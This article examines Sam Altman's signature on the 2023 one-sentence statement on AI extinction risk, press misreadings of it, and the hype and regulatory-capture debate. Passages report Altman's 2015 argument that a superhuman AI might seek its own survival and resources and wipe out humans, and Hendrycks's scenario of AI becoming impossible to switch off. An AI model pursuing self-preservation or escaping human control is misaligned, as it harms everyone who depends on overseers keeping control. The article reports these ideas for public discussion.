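# Sam Altman's signature on the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI

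## What Altman signed, and what he had said before (2015 to May 2023)

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." Hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures had signed it, including Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

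Some people cite Altman's signature as an admission from inside the industry that AI could kill everyone. Others call it advertising, a bid for rules that would suit OpenAI, or evidence that Altman does not act on what he signs. All of these readings depend on the statement's 22 words and on the many things Altman had said in public before he signed.

### One sentence instead of a letter

David Krueger, then a machine-learning professor at the University of Cambridge, suggested the one-sentence format because he thought it would draw a broader group of signatories than a long letter. He later told Canadian members of parliament that for most of his time in the field, his colleagues had treated human extinction from AI as taboo and feared for their careers if they raised it. CAIS gave a similar reason in the short preamble above the sentence, writing that experts found it difficult to voice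 concern about the most severe risks. The center also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. In game theory, common knowledge requires that people each hold a view, know that the others hold it, and know that the others know.

In an interview with Roose (2023) for *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their worries only in private.

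Hendrycks left out policy on purpose. He told Roose that he did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that "dilutes the message". He also told Fortune that with a longer text, "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). He hoped that the sentence would prompt others to think about policies. But without those details, readers cannot learn from the text what any particular signatory wants done.

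CAIS first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google that same month so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. Roose reported that it then reached several of the large AI companies, where some employees signed. On this account, other people had chosen the wording before it reached OpenAI and Altman signed it. CAIS checked signatures by email confirmation or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), so there is no serious doubt that the signature is his.

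### Who signed and who did not

Roose counted more than 350 signatories on the first day. They included over 100 professors of AI, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize) at the top of the list. The heads of three leading AI companies signed: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. People from outside computing also signed, including the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the musician Grimes. Signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia and India, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*.

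Altman's name is fourth on the list. CAIS sorted the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures" and put Altman in the second group, though it put Hassabis and Amodei in the first. The press release was headlined "Top AI Scientists Warn", but Altman was not one of those scientists by the center's own sorting. Others at OpenAI also signed, including chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, chief technology officer Mira Murati, co-founder John Schulman, head of policy research Miles Brundage and board member Adam D'Angelo.

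No leader of Meta signed, as CAIS pointed out in its press release. Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed by the day of publication. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or from Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Meyer noted that Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were also missing. Both had signed a more demanding letter two months earlier, so not signing this statement is poor evidence that someone thought AI was safe.

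### The sentence, phrase by phrase

"Mitigating" means making smaller. A signatory does not have to believe that anyone can bring the risk to zero.

The phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" presupposes that such a risk exists. This is the statement's only factual claim, and someone who thought the chance was zero could not honestly sign it. The statement gives no probability or date. It also names no cause, so it covers both a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen and an AI system that pursues goals of its own. Nor does it specify the kind of AI. CAIS wrote of "advanced, future AI systems" in its press release, but the statement refers only to "AI".

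"Should be a global priority" is a judgment about what deserves effort. The word "a" leaves room for other priorities, and in its newsletter a week later CAIS listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponization as further risks that people must address. "Global" suggests that the job is too big for one country or company, but the sentence doesn't assign it to anyone.

Readers most often misread the statement's comparison. "Alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" puts the work of reducing AI risk next to the work of reducing the other two. It does not equate the risks in likelihood or size. CAIS blurred this distinction in its own headline, which described the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War". A signatory can think nuclear war is many times likelier than extinction from AI and still accept the sentence, because extinction would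 kill everyone. With about eight billion people alive, a one in a hundred chance of extinction would mean 80 million expected deaths, not counting people who would have lived later. Someone who reasons this way can think extinction is fairly unlikely and still give the work of preventing it very high priority.

So we can infer little from the signatures about how worried the signatories were. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher, had argued that spring for an indefinite halt to advanced AI. He wrote to Fast Company that the sentence sounds true whether you think the problem is more or less under control or expect AI to kill everyone by default: "That's a tent large enough to include me." Hendrycks's own view was stronger than the text he wrote and Altman signed. He wrote to the Australian broadcaster ABC, for its report *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that AI "poses serious risks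 of human extinction".

Signing the statement did not commit Altman to stop building AI, slow down, or support any law. OpenAI could have started training a new model the next morning without violating it. I still would not call the signature empty, and neither should a critic who wants to hold Altman to something.

Altman agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and he runs one of the few companies able to do much of that work. This raises the question of how high the work ranks at OpenAI. But the question arises from his job, and the wording of the statement does not settle it.

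Meyer suspected that the lack of detail attracted Altman because it left the AI companies' future options open. Meyer may be right, but Altman had already publicly stated views far more detailed than the one-sentence statement.

### Altman on extinction, 2015 to early 2023

In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman ran Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and trains startups. That year he wrote a two-part blog post on "superhuman machine intelligence", roughly what people now call superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Altman (2015) wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that its development "is probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other threats were more certain to happen, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate, but he doubted that such a virus would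 kill every human, as he thought superhuman machine intelligence could. This is a stronger comparison than the one in the statement he signed eight years later, which lists AI alongside pandemics without ranking them.

In the post, Altman also describes how AI could cause extinction, which the 2023 statement does not. He imagines a machine that wipes people out while pursuing some other goal, with no more ill will than people have towards bacteria when they wash their hands. Most goals, he argues, could make use of resources that humans are using, if you think about them for long enough. He added that survival would help with many other goals, so a machine might come to pursue it without being asked. He also recalled from his student days in Stanford's AI lab that programs often reach their targets in ways that nobody predicted.

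Altman wrote that it was hard to have strong opinions about whether such machines were ten or a hundred years away. But he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept the danger and then ignore it because it was remote. He wrote of humanity's survival that "it may not be possible". A repost, *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, reproduces both parts, the second of which opens with a section on the need for regulation. Whatever his motives in 2023, Altman cannot have written these posts to sell OpenAI's products, which did not yet exist.

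His best-known remark on the subject comes from the same year and is much harder to weigh. Mike Curtis, an Airbnb vice president, interviewed him on stage at the company's Open Air 2015 conference, where Altman said AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that until then there would be "great companies created with serious machine learning". TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world* gives this fuller wording. *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (Weinberger, 2015), the original report, has a slightly tidier version. Altman made the remark no later than 6 June 2015, when Galef (2015) quoted it in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks.

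TechRadar thinks Altman was joking when he said AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, calls the line at least partly a jest. Taken literally, it would mean that doom is more likely than not, which goes far beyond the 2023 statement, but he hedged it three times in a row, so it should not be read as a forecast. Still, there was a real worry behind the joke. In the same interview he said that in President Obama's place he would commit perhaps $100 billion to research on AI safety, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. The line now circulates online without its date and often without its second half, as Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* complains, so many readers take it for a recent confession by the head of OpenAI.

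By early 2023 Altman was the head of OpenAI and was still talking this way. At a venture capital event he described the worst case as "lights-out for all of us", without saying how likely that was. Fortune (2023) was already calling the phrase infamous that March.

### The March 2023 pause letter

The more demanding letter, which Musk and Wozniak signed, came from the Future of Life Institute at the end of March 2023. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed it. Bengio and Russell later signed the CAIS statement too, which is one reason people confuse the two texts. But unlike the CAIS statement, which didn't call for any action, the pause letter asked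 for a specific act from a handful of companies, plainly including OpenAI.

Altman did not sign the pause letter, so a screenshot of it with his name on it is evidence of a forgery. Before the official release, his name and Bill Gates's headed the list of signatories. Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the Future of Life Institute, told Gorrell in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that both signatures "were fake" and that the institute had removed them. Altman's name appeared again after the release, despite the tighter checks Aguirre had described. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* also reports that someone had impersonated Altman, LeCun and the Chinese president Xi Jinping, and that nobody from OpenAI had signed. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) acknowledges that the letter leaked early onto social media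 and that pranksters added names.

Altman said that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and he objected that an early version had wrongly described OpenAI as already training GPT-5. He said in April that the company was not doing so and would not for some time. Meyer remarked that the complaint about nuance seems inconsistent with his signature in May on a sentence that has none. But a statement of priorities, unlike a request to halt certain training runs, does not need a technical boundary to establish which runs must stop.

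### Licences and an international agency

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the statement, Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said, and he called for government regulation. He supported licensing, which would require developers to get the government's permission before building or releasing certain models. As Roose described it, the rule would cover the makers of large, cutting-edge models, so it would apply to OpenAI but not to most small developers. Critics soon argued that such licences would protect OpenAI from competitors.

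Altman made the second proposal a week before the CAIS statement, in a blog post on the governance of superintelligence written with two other OpenAI executives. They called for cooperation among the leading AI makers, more technical research, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. Altman had therefore used the nuclear comparison in print, to support a proposed institution, before he signed a statement that contained it.

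In a talk that Fortune (2023) reported on 24 May, six days before CAIS published the statement, Altman said that regulators should find a balance between America's traditional hands-off approach to new technology and Europe's more active one. He also said he wanted open-source AI development to thrive.

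## How the signature was reported in May and June 2023

Most newsrooms that covered the statement on 30 May 2023 printed all 22 words of it, but their headlines and opening lines often changed its meaning. The signatories had agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority. Newsrooms instead told many readers that Altman and the others thought AI was as dangerous as nuclear war.

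### What the headlines claimed

The most accurate headlines stayed close to the statement's wording. TheWrap's *AI Leaders Warn* quoted the first half, up to "Should Be a Global Priority". Australia's ABC wrote that the risk "should be a global priority like pandemics and nuclear war", which is a fair paraphrase. TheWrap's opening line was less careful. It said the signatories warned that AI "needs to be taken just as seriously" as the other two dangers, but the statement's word "alongside" allows one priority to rank below another.

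Other editors' headlines turned the statement's comparison into one about the size of the risks. TIME's *AI Is as Risky as Pandemics and Nuclear War, Top CEOs Say* is the clearest example. The South China Morning Post ran an Agence France-Presse story as *AI poses ‘extinction’ risk comparable to nuclear war, pandemics, say experts*, and the Financial Times published Criddle's *AI executives warn its threat to humanity rivals ‘pandemics and nuclear war’* (2023). Business Insider's *AI poses 'extinction' risk comparable to nuclear war* attributed that claim by name to the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, although the statement Altman signed did not make it.

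In TIME and the South China Morning Post, the first sentence was more careful than the headline. Elsewhere, the headline was more careful. SBS's *AI could lead to extinction of humanity, risk should be ‘global priority’* has the priority claim in its headline, but in its first sentence executives "say" that the risk "is the same as" those from pandemics and nuclear war. The Malay Mail (2023) described them as urging policymakers to "equate" the risks. Allen's *A.I. ‘could wipe out humanity’*, in the Daily Mail, had a second headline with "as bad as nuclear war" in quotation marks. British papers often put paraphrases in quotation marks, but a reader who took them literally would think the signatories had used a phrase that is not in the statement.

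The Associated Press story ran under at least two headlines, neither of which compared AI with anything. News 12 New York's *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023) carried a short early version, and KSL's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning* carried a longer one. KSL's wording is close to the statement's presupposition that AI brings some risk of extinction. Both headlines leave out the call to make reducing that risk a priority, which is what the signatories wanted people to act on. At ABC News in the United States, Zahn (2023), in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, wrote that the signatories described a "threat of mass extinction". The statement doesn't use that phrase, and biologists use "mass extinction" for the loss of a large share of all species.

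### Priority, likelihood and severity

"As risky as nuclear war" can mean that two things are equally likely, that they would do equal damage, or that their expected damage (probability times damage) is equal. None of these claims is in the sentence Altman signed. The table below uses invented figures to show the beliefs of an imaginary signatory who would accept only the third.

| Danger | Chance of it happening | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
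|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 20% | 400 million | 80 million |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 800 million | 80 million |
| Extinction from AI | 1% | 8 billion | 80 million |

This person thinks nuclear war is ten times as likely as extinction from AI, but the expected deaths are the same in each row. "Comparable to nuclear war" would be accurate if it referred to expected deaths. "As likely as nuclear war" would be wrong, and so would the Daily Mail's "as bad as nuclear war", because on these figures extinction would kill ten times as many people.

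*AI poses risk of extinction, tech leaders warn in open letter* is the clearest case of confusing priority with likelihood. It opens by saying that AI might be just as likely to wipe out humanity as nuclear war or a pandemic like COVID-19. The comparison with COVID-19 is also odd, because a pandemic that killed well under one percent of the world's population suggests a very small risk of extinction.

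People can set priorities by criteria other than expected deaths. Someone who distrusts small probabilities that nobody can measure may give the last row of the table little weight. Someone else may care most about neglect, meaning how little effort a problem gets for its size. An argument from neglect does not require the threat from AI to equal any other threat. Hendrycks made this kind of argument when he wrote to reporters that the issue was "currently underemphasized relative to the actual level of threat", as quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023).

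Some critics addressed the statement's claim itself. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) disputed that reducing the risk should be an "urgent" priority, though the statement did not use that word.

### Where the comparison came from

The Center for AI Safety had itself compared the size of the risk to that of nuclear war, using the words "on Scale with Nuclear War" in the heading of its press release. CBS News' *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics* said that, "according to an open letter", the risk was "on the scale of nuclear war or pandemics". That phrase is not in the letter, though the press release heading has very similar wording.

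That heading also left out pandemics, as did the headlines in Business Insider, the Daily Mail and The Spokesman-Review. The comparison sounds more serious without them, because readers in 2023 had just lived through a pandemic.

Further down the release, Hendrycks said that the world had cooperated to reduce the risks of nuclear war and that "the same level of effort is needed" for future AI systems. He was comparing effort rather than danger, but this was still a stronger claim about priority than the statement makes. The release therefore gave reporters three comparisons to choose from, and the loosest was in the largest type. The center deserves a good part of the blame for the coverage that followed. Altman deserves less because he signed the statement, not the press release.

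The New York Times also used "on a par", and Roose's report there contains two further slips. It adds a comma after "societal-scale risks" when quoting the statement, though this hardly affects the meaning. More importantly, it describes all 350 or more signatories as "executives, researchers and engineers working in A.I." CBS News found the philosopher Daniel Dennett on the list, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) mentioned the neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris. Professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology had also signed. A list made up only of AI insiders would carry more technical authority than the real one, and it would also look more like an industry campaign. The San Juan Daily Star repeated both slips when it reprinted Roose's article.

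### Why Altman came first

DW followed the order of the center's list, where Altman is fourth, but many other outlets put him first. Fortune did so twice in one day, in Meyer's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter* and Bove's (2023) *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*. Meyer also called Altman "top of the list", meaning the list of people who had not signed the March 2023 pause letter, though the phrase could be mistaken for the order of the signatures. Futurism called him "probably the biggest-deal signatory". The Greek site Protothema reposted Futurism's story under the headline *OpenAI CEO signs letter warning AI could cause Human “Extinction*, which mentions no other signatory.

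Altman's face also illustrated both Fortune articles and the stories at KSL, Business Insider, SBS and CBS News. SBS and CBS News wrongly captioned him as the "inventor" of ChatGPT, which a team at OpenAI built while he ran the company. Academic writing has continued to feature him prominently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) opens with the one-sentence statement and a short list of signatories, with Altman first and Hinton fourth.

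Professors had warned about AI before, but this statement was signed by the heads of three competing companies that were all building the technology. TIME explained that the March letter had lacked support from the most powerful people at AI companies, while many of the new statement's top signatories held such positions. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* repeated a remark by Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who called the statement "without precedent." She asked when anyone had last heard entrepreneurs tell the public that their own technology could wipe out the human race.

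Altman had published the same worry in 2015. The news in 2023 was that he had signed a statement of it together with his rivals. Few reports mentioned that support at the big technology companies was limited. The Spokesman-Review counted 38 signatories from Google DeepMind but noted that Sundar Pichai, who ran DeepMind's owner, Google, and Satya Nadella, who ran OpenAI's biggest investor, Microsoft, had not signed.

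The focus on Altman made it harder to see that academics had begun the effort. O'Brien interviewed Krueger for the Associated Press and described him as an academic who had helped push for the letter and whom others used to mock for his concerns. Krueger appears at the very end of that report, and the short version on News 12 New York omits him. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) attributed the statement to "industry professionals", although her next sentence identified Hinton as an emeritus professor. Someone who read only this coverage could reasonably have suspected that the AI companies had organised the warning.

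The short Associated Press version also omits Hendrycks's comment to O'Brien that nobody was claiming GPT-4 or ChatGPT already posed this kind of danger, but it mentions worries over "highly capable AI chatbots such as ChatGPT". Readers of that version could easily conclude that Altman had signed a warning about ChatGPT, which his company was selling.

The statement includes no explanation of how AI could cause extinction, so reporters had to find one elsewhere. The Spokesman-Review described fears that the technology "grows sentient and attempts to destroy humans", but Krueger told O'Brien that AI would not need to be self-aware or set its own goals to threaten humanity. When CBS News asked Hendrycks for examples, he gave some that do not require a sentient machine. He described people using AI to design a bioweapon and people deliberately releasing a hostile AI. He also described a slower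 path, in which companies hand more and more of the economy to AI to stay competitive, until nobody can switch it off.

### How governments responded

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, replied that his government was "looking very carefully at this" and that he wanted people who had seen the reports to feel reassured. Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, called AI one of the most powerful technologies of our time and said that people had to reduce its risks before they could seize its opportunities. Neither said how likely they thought extinction was or committed their government to a particular law.

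Lazar and colleagues pointed out on the day of publication that 10 Downing Street and a White House document on AI strategy had already mentioned the risk of extinction from AI. Roose reported that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris earlier that month to talk about regulation. Both governments therefore already knew of the risk, though the statement may have made it easier for officials to discuss it in public.

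According to DW, the statement came out to coincide with a Trade and Technology Council meeting in Sweden, where American and European officials expected to discuss AI rules. The same day, EU officials said Thierry Breton, the EU's industry chief, would meet Altman in San Francisco in June to discuss how OpenAI would apply the EU's planned AI law.

### Errors about what Altman did

Altman did not write the statement. No major outlet seems to have reported outright that he did, but loose phrasing implied it. The Agence France-Presse story in the South China Morning Post described the sentence as something more than 350 signatories "wrote in a letter", and a line under the headline reported Altman as saying that tackling the risks should be "a global priority".

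Altman also did not call for limits on AI by signing the statement, although he had told the Senate two weeks earlier that he wanted some. MPR News reported in *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) that the experts had warned "it is time to impose limits", and Michigan Public, another American public radio station, ran the story as *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed* (2023). As Bove wrote, the statement, unlike the March letter, set out no specific goals beyond discussion.

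Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* understated the differences between the pause letter and the statement on extinction risk, describing the letter as "similar" and "slightly lengthier". The letter runs to several hundred words and makes a concrete demand.

Finally, Altman signed a warning about the risk of extinction, not a prediction that it would happen. AppleInsider's *AI could lead humanity to extinction if not controlled, claims experts* turned that risk into a forecast by reporting that, according to the experts, AI "will be as dangerous as pandemics and nuclear war". The error persists partly because people confuse the signature with Altman's half-joking remark in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Afifi-Sabet (2026) was still presenting that remark in June 2026, in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*. Altman's more recent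 warnings are conditional, like the sentence he signed. In September 2026 he described two ways that AI progress "could go very badly and that we must avoid", according to Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*.

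## The charges of hype and regulatory capture, and the replies (from June 2023)

Critics began to question the signatories' motives on the day CAIS published the statement. Some argued that warnings of extinction advertise AI. Others argued that the warnings distract from harm AI already does, or that they prepare the public for rules that would protect OpenAI and its largest rivals. Each charge needs its own evidence, though people often group them all under "hype". The charges can also conflict, because a company that wants to distract lawmakers hopes for fewer rules, while one that wants to shut out competitors may hope for more.

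### Doom as advertising

Critics who make the charge of hype argue that when the head of a company tells the public that its technology could kill everyone, listeners conclude that the technology must be extraordinarily powerful. Investors and customers want powerful technology, so the company profits from the warning. Some critics add that the company's head gave the warning for this reason.

The Atlantic published the best-known version of the hype charge three days after the statement, in *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR* (Wong, 2023), which also ran under the headline "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy". Wong quoted the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington as saying, "It makes the product seem more powerful", and wrote that an investor would conclude, "You'd be a fool not to invest." Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science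 that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Brian Merchant had already argued in a March column, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), that for someone in Altman's position "apocalyptic doomsaying" serves "your marketing strategy".

Wong saw another benefit for the companies. If critics later grew angry, executives could reply that they had publicly begged for regulation. Wong compared this to the way tobacco and oil companies handle a crisis.

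Both benefits are plausible, but none of these critics showed that OpenAI had won a customer or an investor because of the statement. Warnings can also frighten customers and attract regulators. It is harder still to infer a motive from a benefit, and some critics declined to do so. An essay in Undark includes the line "Doomsaying is great marketing", but in the same essay, as published in The Wire, the writer calls some of the signatories friends and most of them "genuinely concerned". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people shouting "hold me back!" before a fight, then told Popular Science, "They mean well. Most of them."

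The charge also rested on a judgment about the technology. Wong wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 had improved on earlier models only incrementally, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, told him that there were no "fundamental step changes in how these systems work". That judgment now looks weak. In the summer of 2026 a US administration that publicly opposed AI regulation restricted or delayed access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI because it feared cyberattacks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This does not prove the warning right, since an AI that can break into computer systems is still a long way from one that can kill everyone. But a company with such a product has less need of a frightening story to make it sound powerful. Wong's own follow-up, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), described the industry's apocalyptic voices as "harder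 to dismiss" in its subheading.

### Attention to present harms

The charge of distraction assumes that the press, lawmakers and funders have limited attention. More attention to extinction would leave less for the harm that AI does today, and that harm would continue. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, told Wong that the "sci-fi narrative" in the statement "distracts us from those tractable areas that we could start working on today". Wong's examples of current harms included racist facial recognition, biased medical diagnoses and sexist recruiting software.

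Timnit Gebru is an AI researcher who says Google fired her for raising concerns about the technology. In May 2023, before the statement, she said that talk of AI thinking for itself "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool" (Fortune, 2023), which lets the builders blame the tool for what they have done. In June, at the digital rights conference RightsCon, she called such talk "a diversion tactic" by people who had put billions of dollars into AI companies. Ryan-Mosley (2023), in *It's time to talk about the real AI risks*, also quoted Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, who asked "Whose extinction?" and found the worry "a bit cynical" when AI was already harming marginalised people.

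Gebru's point applies to some of the signatories' speeches better than to the sentence they signed, which does not ascribe agency to AI.

Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" He told Popular Science that it would be reckless either to prioritise present harms exclusively or to ignore them. Brauner and Chan (2023), who had volunteered to help draft the statement and collect signatures, gave a fuller answer that August. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, they argued that present and future harms share causes. One is that developers cannot reliably make AI systems do what they intend. Brauner and Chan described a health system's algorithm that was meant to direct care to the neediest patients but used past spending as a measure of need. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them.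 Another cause is competition, which rewards companies for releasing products before testing them properly. In their view, independent audits would therefore help with both kinds of harm, though they accepted that the two sometimes require different work.

These replies establish that a society can work on both problems, but whether it does is an empirical question. Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about current harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). This is some evidence that the topic doesn't distract individuals from current harms. Legislatures and research funders, however, can't spend the same hour or dollar on both problems. The same overview cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented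 harms less visible.

Some critics also think that talk of extinction attracts hype and investment, which then crowd out work on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the resulting boom made people more afraid. If so, the boom would have happened without the statement.

### How fear could lead to capture

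Regulatory capture happens when an industry comes to dominate the people who regulate it. George Stigler, the economist who formalised the theory, held that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, a line that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) repeats. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture doesn't require bribery, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) explains one way it can happen without wrongdoing. Regulators of an advanced technology need expert advice, but private companies employ many of the experts, whose advice may skew the rules in those companies' favour. The paper favours regulating the most capable models but concedes that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold the licences.

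In the classic version of the charge against Altman, executives warn of extinction, governments respond with licensing, and large companies keep their market because rivals cannot afford to enter. Much of the cost of a licence is the same for a large developer as for a small one. Suppose certifying a model costs $20 million. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion would pay 0.2 percent of that revenue, while a startup with annual revenue of $10 million would pay two years' revenue. A volunteer project that gives its model away may have no revenue at all.

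The critics in The Atlantic feared that the companies would weaken regulation. Whittaker told Wong that calls for a new AI agency were "an attempt at regulatory sabotage", since the companies would "shape, hollow out, and effectively sabotage" it. Safiya Noble, who studies the internet at UCLA, said that people had been asking for specific rules on fairness for decades, but the companies talked instead about rules "favorable to their interests". On this account, Altman wanted rules too weak or too remote to constrain OpenAI, whereas on the classic account of regulatory capture he wanted strict rules that only OpenAI and a few others could meet. Both would harm the public, so both fit the definition in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024): industry influence that leads to policy outcomes "detrimental to the public interest".

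The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected that CAIS's publicity was connected to the executives' calls for regulation, and noted that the center's funding was opaque. The Los Angeles Times reported his suspicion but gave no evidence of a link. It also reported that Facebook had once asked for regulation and then got a say when lawmakers wrote the rules.

### The capability threshold

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), the blog post in which Altman had proposed an international agency, also contained an answer to the charge of regulatory capture. He, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models "below a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The agency would inspect, audit and restrict only systems above the threshold. The three men thought the risks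 of existing systems were on the level of other internet technologies, so GPT-4 fell below the threshold.

Altman repeated the proposal at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco in June. He wanted certification, external audits and safety tests for models "way above any model scale that we have today", but little regulation for startups and open-source models below a "very high capability threshold". He called accusing OpenAI of regulatory capture a "transparently, intellectually dishonest response", as quoted in Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*.

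The exemption is a good answer to anyone who thought Altman wanted to license every startup. Under his proposal, a small developer in 2023 would have needed no licence, and the first companies to need one would probably have been OpenAI and its closest rivals. But a critic who had read the exemption could still object to it in good faith, as Bryson already had in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*. She complained that it would spare products already on sale, including OpenAI's, from ordinary checks such as audits. She also thought that the burden on companies above the threshold would suit the company closest to it, and paraphrased OpenAI's position as "Given I'm already in the lead, this should help me more than hurt me".

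The exemption's effect depends on how the threshold changes over time. Altman and his co-authors gave no figure for it, but wrote that the cost of building superintelligence falls each year and that more groups are trying. If regulators kept the threshold fixed, smaller developers would cross it as costs fell, and a rule that at first applied only to the leaders would become a barrier to everyone behind them. Raising it repeatedly would keep small developers exempt, but would also exempt increasingly powerful models. Officials would have to choose, and many of the people who best understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. The exemption therefore leaves plenty of room for capture when officials set the threshold and each time they revise it.

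### Ng, LeCun and Hassabis

In late October 2023, days before a British government summit on AI safety, Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and teaches at Stanford, called that fear "a weapon for lobbyists", according to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*.

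In its summary, Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) goes further than its headline and accuses the companies of "lying". Ng did not name Altman in the words TechNewsWorld quoted. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) contrasted Ng's view with Altman's signature in May, and added that Ng had taught Altman machine learning at Stanford.

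In a thread on X quoted by Futurism, Yann LeCun wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". If their "fearmongering campaigns" succeeded, he warned, "a small number of companies will control AI". He expected governments to regulate open-source AI out of existence, leaving the technology to a few firms on the American West Coast and in China.

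Hassabis answered two days later: "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann." According to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, he denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. He listed near-term harms such as misinformation and bias, then misuse by bad actors, and then the longer-term risk that people might fail to control very advanced systems. He wanted to discuss regulation well before "the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". This is a reasonable reply to the charge of distraction and a reason to start early, but it does not address LeCun's main worry about who would be left in the market afterwards.

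If a commercial interest is enough to discredit Altman's warning, it also discredits LeCun's reassurance, because LeCun's employer, Meta, had one too. Meta relied on open models such as LLaMA, as The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* noted, and strict licensing could have hurt the company. By December, technology leaders in both camps were lobbying for rules that would favour them, according to The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023).

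### Sincere belief and commercial benefit

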